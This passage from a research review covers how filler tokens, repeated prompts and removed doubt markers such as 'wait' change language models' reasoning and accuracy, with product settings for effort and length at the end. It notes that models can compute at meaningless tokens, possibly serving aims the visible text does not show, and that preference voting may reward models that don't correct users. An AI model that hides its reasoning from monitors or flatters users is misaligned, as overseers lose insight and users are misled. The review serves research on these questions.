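Whether a missing caveat does harm depends on how readers use caveats. Eikema and colleagues point to two experiments with human readers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when it gave its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

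In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how a system's hedges affected people answering medical questions. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

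Readers may therefore trust a short, flat answer less because it lacks an explanation, but more because it lacks a hedge. Neither experiment measured the combined effect of asking a model to be brief. Hedges also have limits, since people differ widely in what they take a word such as "likely" to mean, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note.

Readers may even encourage models to leave out corrections. Berenstein found almost no link between a model's resistance to false premises and its rating on LM Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Berenstein suspects that voters favour models that don't contradict them. If developers train models on preferences like these, a model may learn to answer a misleading question without correcting it, however long the answer is allowed to be.

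## Experiments that keep the tokens but remove their meaning

Kurtulush's tests could not separate the effect of written steps from the effect of the extra forward passes used to write them. Researchers can separate the two by putting filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The model runs its layers at every dot, and later positions can use what it computed there, but the dots contain no steps. Dots should therefore help if a chain of thought helps because of the extra passes, but not if it helps because of what the tokens contain. Caveats can't explain a gain from dots, because dots contain none.

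### Early tests and a trained exception

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a large model's reasoning with strings of ellipses, up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for each question. The ellipses did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tests. When another model reworded the reasoning but kept its meaning, accuracy stayed about the same. Both results suggest that the content mattered. However, written reasoning had added more than 5 points on only one of the eight tests, a set of algebra problems on which accuracy went from 28% to 43%. On the other seven, there was little improvement for the ellipses to reproduce.

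*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites a second test, from 2023, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit either. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K in that test but showed no clear gain on three other tasks. To find out whether a transformer could learn to use dots at all, Pfau and colleagues trained a tiny four-layer model from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM.

The model gets a list of short digit strings, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. Dots suit this puzzle because the model can process all the pairs in parallel, using each dot to add a different pair in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next.

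When the list had 12 strings, the model solved every problem with dots. Without dots it got 66% right, which is close to guessing, even after five times as much training. When the list had six strings, it could learn the task with or without dots.

But the model learned to use dots only from particular training data, in which half of the examples wrote out all the pair sums. Training on dots alone left it no better than a model without them. Training also usually failed when later steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. An ordinary language model therefore seemed unlikely to learn the skill from ordinary text.

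### More room but no more steps

Filler dots, like a longer prompt, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom as a written reasoning step can, even if the model writes the dot itself. Pfau and colleagues explain that a polynomial number of filler tokens therefore adds gates to the equivalent circuit without adding depth, so the model stays within TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Filler also hardly changes a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do between readable points.

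In the cup game, for example, dots could give a model more places to store the combined effect of each group of swaps, but not more rounds in which to combine the groups.

Extra blank tokens can still help with problems inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that slightly idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers and enough blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Their construction uses one blank token for each combination of positions the problem requires the model to consider. For triples from a list of n items, that would be about n³ tokens, although the model that Pfau and colleagues trained needed only about n². If a transformer with blank tokens can also repeat some of its layers a number of times proportional to log n, it can solve problems outside TC0, assuming the standard conjectures hold.

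In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that models using a fixed number of bits for each number, as real ones do, can solve more problems with blank tokens than without. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity when given blank tokens but apparently could not learn it otherwise.

These theorems don't rule out gains on serial problems of ordinary size, since extra tokens might make a model more reliable on problems its layers could already handle.

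### Newer models gain without special training

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that recent models had started to benefit from filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems rose from 45% when it answered immediately to 51% when only the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well.

The prompt described the numbers as extra space for the model to process the problem. That description, rather than the numbers themselves, might have improved the answers, so Greenblatt varied the wording.

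| What Opus 4.5 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler and the usual explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler without an explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The usual explanation but no filler | 45.8% |

Only the filler itself made a difference, so the explanation can't account for the gain.

The effect was larger on chains of facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the same filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14 points to 60% on two-hop questions, and by 16 points to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 gained 14 points on two hops but only 2 on three. Each step of a three-hop question depends on the one before, so Gemini's gain there suggests that it wasn't making full use of its layers without the filler.

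### Repeating the question

Greenblatt found a similar gain when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Weaker models benefited from repeats more reliably than from filler. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the first model to show a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone described it.

A repeated question is a weaker test than a row of dots because its tokens have meaning. A model reads from left to right, so it can't take the end of a prompt into account when it processes the start, unless it is reading a second copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, argue that this is why repetition helps. They tested seven models and found significant gains in 47 of 70 comparisons and no significant losses. The gains were larger when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question,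 as their explanation predicts. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, and Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

Earlier results were less consistent. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) found that performance peaked at two or three readings and then declined. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the accompanying passage, and found no significant improvement in five models.

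Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with periods to the same length as the repeated version, and this didn't help. DeepSeek V3, one of the models they tested, gained a lot from dots in a later study. The two studies used different tasks and different prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods, whereas the later study first gave DeepSeek V3 five worked examples that contained filler.

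### Reading what the model computes at the dots

That later study, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), used two large open models, so the researchers could examine internal states as well as answers. They chose tasks whose intermediate values they could name in advance. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
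| One fact and a sum | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | |
| Two facts and a sum | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A fact about a fact | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Several linked equations with made-up variable names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question did not help on these tasks. We would expect this if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because computation at positions before the question can't use information from it. A scrambled counting sequence or alphabet helped less than an orderly one. Another large model, Qwen3 480B, gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition, so not every model of this size benefits.

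Brauer and colleagues then ran three tests to find out what the models were doing. The first measured attention, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave up to 16% of its attention in a middle layer to the question. With filler, it gave 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the filler. The filler positions also attended to the question, so information was passing from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

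The second test used the logit lens, which converts a lower layer's output into token probabilities as if it came from the top layer. This shows which word or number the output most resembles. For a question like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first number (74) typically appeared at the first few dots and the second (6) at later ones. Their sum (80) appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

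These readings show that the values are present, but the model might not use them. The third test therefore used pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. The researchers copied the states that DeepSeek V3 had stored at the dots for one question into its run on the other. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the dots, while copying the other 41 had very little effect.

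This is strong evidence that the model uses what it computes at the dots. But with 100 dots, the model switched outright to the other question's answer only 13% of the time, and 6% on the systems of equations, so it must still get much of what it needs elsewhere, probably from the question itself.

### How well the hidden values can be recovered

In the second test the researchers already knew which numbers to look for, but they also built a method that works without the right answers. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the model and subtracts whatever appears for every question. It then adds up the scores and passes the top 50 tokens to another language model, which guesses the intermediate values without seeing the question. With the better of the two models used for guessing, the correct values were among the top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the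 task and the model being studied.

The judge contributed a lot to some of these figures. On the two-fact task, both numbers were among DeepSeek V3's top two numeric tokens only 35% of the time, while the judge found both 82% of the time. When the researchers replaced the true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still scored 39%, presumably because the list contained names of elements whose atomic numbers it could look up. The systems of equations offered no such clues, and the method recovered the hidden variable 82% of the time with or without a judge.

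Brauer and colleagues scored only questions that the model had answered correctly, and every hidden value was a number or a name. The method might miss a plan or intention that doesn't correspond to any particular word. It also needs access to internal states, which outsiders don't have for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

### Gains that depend on the filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested more models (13) and more kinds of filler (17), including prime numbers and the names of animals and US states, and found gains of up to 13 points. The table shows some of its results with counting from 1 to 100 as the filler, on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers.

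| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. The researchers could not stop the model from reasoning in writing, so they discarded the responses in which it did. In one check, they discarded about 90% of responses. The remaining problems were probably easier than average.

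If filler only provided room for computation, its content shouldn't matter. Content mattered fairly little for Opus 4.5, since almost every kind of filler helped and none did harm, but it mattered a great deal for Qwen3-235B. Several fillers lowered that model's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when there were ten, and others did the reverse. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut accuracy from 91% to almost zero because the model's style of response changed from short answers to very long text. An unusual filler could presumably also change the style for the better.

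*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found similarly mixed results on multiple-choice tests. Some fillers added up to 12.4 points, mostly in smaller models, while more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely harmed most of them. Greenblatt, by contrast, found the ability mainly in strong models, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

Training has not reliably increased the benefit of filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to write filler before its answers and rewarded correct answers. Its multiplication improved, but it then did about as well without filler (73.2%) as with it (73.6%). Training it on filler written by Opus 4.5 did not make filler helpful either. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with a method that trains models to use filler inside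 fixed blocks as a workspace.

### Can filler help without working on the question?

Better performance with filler doesn't prove the model used the filler to work on the question. Extra tokens also move the answer further from the question, change how the model spreads its attention, and may act as a cue that the prompt calls for a certain kind of response. Greenblatt's controls rule out the instruction's wording as the cause, but not these other effects.

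Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by blocking the filler positions from reading anything that came before them. Without worked examples, counting had raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. With the block, the score was still 60.7%. The blocked filler couldn't have helped compute the answer, so almost all of the gain must have come from something else.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) also reports that long runs of punctuation improved reasoning, even when they came before the question. The researchers trace the gain to a shift in the activity of the model's first layer, and they got a similar improvement by producing the shift directly, with no extra tokens. But filler before the question made no clear difference to Opus 4.5's multiplication score, although filler after the question raised it by about 9 points.

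Filler probably works in more than one way. Position and style don't easily explain the transplant results, because both questions in a pair had the same filler in the same places and only the stored contents differed. So at least part of DeepSeek V3's gain on simple sums and equations comes from work on the question. Most of Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication apparently comes from something else. The cause is less certain for closed models such as Opus 4.5, because nobody outside the companies that make them can run these internal tests.

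### How much of a chain of thought filler can replace

Filler provides most of the benefit of a chain of thought only when the work divides into independent parts. Pfau and colleagues trained small models on a second puzzle, counting pairs of items that sum to zero. The models got 78.7% right when answering at once, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler gave about 90% of the improvement that written steps did.

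On Greenblatt's competition problems, filler supplied a far smaller share of the gain from written reasoning, about an eighth, because Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of them when it could reason in writing. Baherwani and colleagues also describe their gains as small compared with those from explicit reasoning.

Comparing the model's internal states helps explain the difference. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it worked on the systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successively higher layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The computation at the dots looked more like an ordinary forward pass with extra positions than like a hidden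 chain of thought, although this comparison covers only one task.

For multi-step problems, most of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from the results written in it, not from the number of tokens. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found when they removed the words from written multiplications and kept the numbers. Shortening a model's reasoning could still lower its score by a few points, because the model would have fewer token positions in which to do computation it doesn't write down. If so, a developer might recover those points by adding filler to the prompt, but filler would not replace a missing step.

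The experiments also show that a model's text does not record all of its computation. DeepSeek V3 can recall a fact, use it in a sum and give the result with only a row of dots between the question and the answer. Baherwani and colleagues found that such computation can also serve aims that the text does not show. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only on short artificial tasks.

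## Experiments that remove expressions of doubt from reasoning

A phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" has a meaning, unlike filler dots, which only add forward passes. A model that writes the phrase halfway through a problem will often go back and check its work, and the check can change the answer. Removing the phrase from a chain of thought may therefore affect the computation, even though the phrase isn't a step in a calculation and would count as a caveat in a finished answer.

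We therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a deleted phrase was a caveat or part of the computation. We also need to know what the model would have done after writing it. Researchers have tested this by adding and removing doubt markers, the words and phrases a model uses to question its own steps, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

### The argument that unwritten doubt does nothing

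Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, first examine how ordinary models fail at mathematics. GPT-5 judged that 58% of the wrong solutions from five Qwen models failed by repeating themselves, drifting off topic or building on invented facts. At step 245, one solution to a geometry problem was still restating an identity from step 7, because nothing in the solution looked like an error that would prompt a correction.

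Ordinary models successfully corrected themselves in under 1% of their solutions, nearly always after a visibly impossible result, such as a negative angle. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves far more often, and in 22% to 35% of those cases no visible error prompted the correction.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model writes down its doubt. A model may have an internal estimate that its current path is unreliable, but each new token depends on the text so far, so an estimate that never reaches the text is "informationally inert". Once the model writes "Hmm, I'm not sure", the doubt can affect later steps.

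They also prove that occasional doubts are enough to reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer to a target of η bits. If the model starts with H₀ bits of uncertainty, each written doubt removes at least δ bits, and each token is a doubt with probability at least ρ, then the expected number of tokens needed is at most (H₀ − η)/(ρδ). With 4 bits at the start, a target of 0.5, half a bit removed per doubt and one doubt per 100 tokens, the bound is 3.5/(0.01 × 0.5) = 700 tokens.

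The proof assumes that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty, which is the point in dispute. It also measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### Internal states can carry doubt too

Unwritten doubt is probably not literally inert, because each forward pass reads the internal states that the model stored at earlier positions as well as the tokens themselves. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted the states stored at a row of dots, the model's answer shifted even though the dots looked the same. If an unwritten number can influence later tokens this way, an unwritten estimate of reliability probably can too.

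Models seem to have internal estimates of whether their output is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites several studies in which a simple linear formula could predict correctness from a model's internal states, though mostly in models without long reasoning. If a model writes "wait" because of an internal doubt, that doubt has already affected its choice of token.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. If a doubt forms in the model's last few layers, all the layers can process it only if the model writes it out, as with any half-finished result. A written "wait" also makes a check more likely to come next, because checks often follow the word in the text that reasoning models learn from. The word creates an opportunity for more computation but adds no new facts about the problem, since the model derived it from text that was already there.

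### Adding doubt to failed attempts

To test whether written doubt helps, Kim and colleagues collected failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models on three mathematics tests. They cut each solution off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and let the model continue four times. In some runs they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

Inserting the phrases of doubt recovered around 15% of the failed attempts, even though the phrases didn't indicate what was wrong. Continuing from the same point without them also recovered some attempts, but almost none when the cut came 90% of the way through. The advantage of inserting doubt was largest there, so a second chance alone can't explain that advantage.

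All four inserted phrases expressed doubt or proposed a check. The researchers didn't test a neutral sentence of the same length, so we can't tell from the results whether any interruption would help. The researchers also chose only solutions they knew to be wrong, so a user couldn't expect a 15% gain across all problems. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. Correcting 15% of the other 20 would add three right answers, but if the same phrase made 4% of the 80 right answers wrong, the gain would disappear.

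Reasoning models' spontaneous expressions of doubt mostly occur when nothing is wrong. In a sample of 320 solutions from four models, GPT-5 judged that an average of 24.4% of these doubts concerned reasoning that was wrong. The figure ranged from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Kim and colleagues argue that even unreliable doubts are useful if nothing else would flag the errors. That is reasonable, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the reasoning was wrong overall. If a quarter of all the reasoning in these solutions were wrong, doubts placed at random would identify errors just as well.

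Expressing doubt may also help a model that doesn't find its mistake. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, cut off solutions just after an error and asked Qwen3 models to continue. Given a worked solution, the models reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time. A separate test asked them whether partial solutions were correct. Even with the worked solution, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. A model can evidently recover by solving the problem again without identifying the error, so writing "Wait" may sometimes help just by starting another attempt.

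### Training a model not to express doubt

Kim and colleagues also blocked nine doubt markers in two DeepSeek models, and performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes still expressed doubt with phrases that weren't blocked, such as "But hold on" or "On closer look".

To prevent this, the researchers retrained five models on solutions the models had written themselves. To get these solutions, they told each model to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps" and kept 800 that reached the correct answer. They then tested the retrained models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

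The scores depend on whether the program always picks the most probable token or draws at random among the likely ones. The second method works much better for DeepSeek's models. The table includes the original models' scores under the first method where the paper gives them.

| Model | Original, better setting | Original, most probable token | After training without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
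| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | not given | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Most of the fall from 80.0% to 43.3%, the paper's most striking result, may be an artefact of how the models were tested. For scores of this kind, Kim and colleagues mainly had the model choose the most probable token at each step, but they reported the original models under whichever setting gave the higher score. If they tested the retrained 32B model with the most probable token, the fair comparison is with the original model's 50.0% under that setting, which means 13 problems solved instead of 15. The other models' scores also fell, which makes a real effect more likely, but for the three Qwen models the difference is only two to four problems.

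The training data may have differed in other ways too. A model told not to express doubt may also skip checks, and the problems it still solves are probably easier than average.

Models can learn to express doubt from equally few examples. Kim and colleagues trained several models on 800 long solutions that each contained "wait" 77 times on average. Three Qwen models improved, one to 2.6 times its original score, but other models got much worse on the same data. The models that got worse had given the doubt markers very low probabilities before training. Copying the words evidently isn't enough if a model can't follow them with useful work.

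### When the teacher already knows the solution

A companion study, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), examines a training method that removes expressions of doubt as a side effect. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, receives a problem and its worked solution. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and learns to imitate the teacher.

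On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens and 182.5 doubt markers when it worked alone. With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 markers. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct solutions, either ones it wrote alone or ones it wrote with the solution in its prompt.

| Test | Original model | Trained on its unaided solutions | Trained on solutions written with help |
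|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH-500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

This is stronger evidence than the 32B result because the drops are large on all four tests and retraining alone can't be the cause, since training on unaided solutions caused little change.

In chemistry, self-distillation shortened responses and raised scores faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to the variety of problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions come in only six types, and the test uses the same types. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use new ones.

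In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on between one and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly produced high training scores and responses up to eight times shorter. The model could apparently solve familiar problems without expressing doubt, but it did worse on unseen problems, especially when the training set was smallest.

In the companion study, Kim and colleagues also penalised doubt directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a token more or less likely depending on how good the whole solution was. They overrode this for ten doubt markers, so that training always made those markers less likely, even in correct solutions. The DeepSeek model's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation.

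They call this causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. The experiment shows that penalising these words can reduce accuracy. But penalising any ten common words in correct solutions might do some harm, so repeating the experiment with equally common neutral words would be a useful check.

### Doubt or length?

All of these results share a weakness, which is that text with less doubt is usually also shorter. In the companion study, the solutions a model wrote with the solution in its prompt were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones. They also contained fewer markers of doubt, about 5 per 1,000 tokens compared with 14, so they weren't just shorter. But a model that is given the solution can also skip the search for a method. A student model that imitates its output has to produce the right step without searching, so it loses the computation that the search would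 have provided.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with a teacher that saw the solution. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five models, by up to 17% in relative terms. The trained models also wrote fewer markers of checking, backtracking and hedging, even after adjustment for length, so length alone does not explain the drop in these markers.

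The researchers also trained a small Qwen3 model with a larger one as the teacher. When the teacher was given only the problem, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher was also given the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Both runs limited training solutions to 4,096 tokens, so the limit can't explain the difference. A teacher that has the solution rarely has to revise its reasoning, so it gives "wait" a low probability even at points where the student would benefit from a check. The student learns to avoid the word too, although it doesn't have the solution.

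But the teacher that saw the solution also made the student's responses shorter. Kaur and colleagues found most of the harm when models could write 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models trained by self-distillation matched or outperformed the originals, presumably because they finished more of their answers. We would expect this pattern whether the training removed useful doubts or only useful intermediate steps.

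In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) cut long solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and built a training set of the same size, 28 million tokens, from each version. Models trained on the sets with the most rechecking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the sets with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later rechecking for only 0.3, so the training evidently did little to teach models to correct themselves. The solutions with the most rechecking were also about twice as long as those with the least, so even this experiment doesn't fully separate doubt from length.

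A better control would use pairs of solutions with the same steps and the same length, but with the expressions of doubt in one replaced by neutral phrases such as "Next, consider" in the other. If models trained on either version performed equally well, the benefit would come from the steps rather than the doubt. A second comparison could keep every expression of doubt and cut the repeated algebra, to show how much length alone matters.

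### Less doubt without lower accuracy

Some models perform nearly as well when they can't write "wait". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) stopped three models trained by reinforcement learning from writing 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check".

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Change in length | AIME 2025 accuracy | Change in length |
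|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | −26% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | −16% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

Some checking continued without the banned words. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and verified its solution in both equations, while the unrestricted model derived essentially the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues counted any response that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, which favours methods that shorten the text.

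The ban did more damage to smaller Qwen3 models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, which lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think that such models depend more on the familiar structure of the text. Kim and colleagues blocked doubt markers in DeepSeek models that were also trained by imitation, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

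A newer method, from *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026), produced shorter reasoning and better answers. It changes self-distillation so that the student also learns which earlier parts of its own text the teacher attends to. The table compares it with ordinary self-distillation for Qwen3-4B.

| | Original model | Ordinary self-distillation | With attention training |
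|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on four competitions | 46.8% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| Change in doubt markers per response | | +70.9% | +4.4% |

The improved model expressed far less doubt than the ordinary student but slightly more than the original model, so the study doesn't show that a model improves when it expresses less doubt than before. It does show that more doubt can accompany worse reasoning, since ordinary self-distillation increased expressed doubt and reduced accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same general method reduced doubt. The difference may come from the training setup, because Arib and colleagues' students wrote their training solutions with private reasoning turned off.

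The kind of doubt seems to matter more than the amount. The model with attention training wrote "wait" about half as often per token as the ordinary student, but "check" more than twice as often, which a simple count of markers would not show. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts self-corrections separately from hedges such as "perhaps". It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning strongly reduced self-corrections on AIME 2025, while a variant that also trained the model's confidence largely preserved them.

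### Doubt that changes the answer and caveats that don't

Most rechecking after a model has found an answer doesn't change the answer. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the passages that followed a candidate answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Together, the passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

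Expressing doubt is useful when the model has made an error it would otherwise build on, still has tokens left, and follows the doubt with a real check or a new approach. This is more likely on unfamiliar problems. Removing useful doubt removes computation because the check or new approach no longer follows, even though the deleted words contain no computation themselves. If the model would only have derived the same result yet again, removing the doubt just saves tokens.

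A caveat in a finished answer works differently because the answer is already there. Deleting the caveat would leave the answer unchanged but deprive the reader of a warning. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately after answering. It found no loss of ability, and attributes this to the answer coming first. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise rewarded well-judged confidence only after the reasoning was complete. Strongly overconfident errors became more than ten times rarer, and accuracy did not fall.

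An expression of doubt can therefore affect the model's answer or only inform the reader, depending on when the model writes it. If a model writes "I'm not sure this is right" before it settles on a number, the number may change, but if it writes the sentence afterwards and stops, only the reader can act on it. An instruction to keep the visible answer short can remove this warning without affecting the doubts in the model's private reasoning. Training that discourages "wait" can remove useful checks from the reasoning, even if the model still ends its answers with a caveat.

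## Evidence from deployed products

Current products let developers control private reasoning and visible text separately, though only roughly. Product changes therefore provide evidence about the effect of shortening each, especially when a company changes one of the two settings by mistake and users complain.

### Settings for reasoning and for length

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a setting for how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels from low to max. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, but GPT-6.2 Astra does not support "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with medium as the default.

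These levels guide the model but don't fix a number of tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, the setting is a line in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", and the model's response to that line comes from training.

A cap on output tokens is a hard limit that includes the model's private reasoning, so the model can reach it before writing any answer. Google therefore advises developers who want to save money or time to lower the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

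OpenAI has a verbosity setting for visible text with three levels, which changes the amount of detail but sets no hard limit. Anthropic tells developers to ask for short replies in the prompt, because its effort setting barely changes reply length on Claude Fable 5.2. At lower effort levels, Claude reasons less and also makes fewer tool calls, which are requests to run a command, read a file or search.

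A developer can also remove caveats without asking for brevity. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample instruction against "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" and approval steps based on hypothetical risk. OpenAI offers it to stop the model from pausing work the user has already authorised, but it could presumably also suppress a warning the user needed, even in a long reply.

### Three changes to Claude Code

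In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, each of which cut a different kind of text.

| Change | Dates | Models | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort (high to medium) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results in internal tests, and complaints from users |
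| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Word limits on visible text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Lowering the default effort made the models reason less, so the results are relevant to the lost-computation explanation. Anthropic had expected slightly worse answers in exchange for much shorter waits, and reversed the change when users said they preferred the better answers. But a model at lower effort may also read fewer files before it edits one, so missing information could explain some of the worse results.

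*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports scores for newer models at different effort levels. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 hard programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort and 61% at max. Fable 5.1 had no tools in that test, so extra searching can't explain the 8-point difference.

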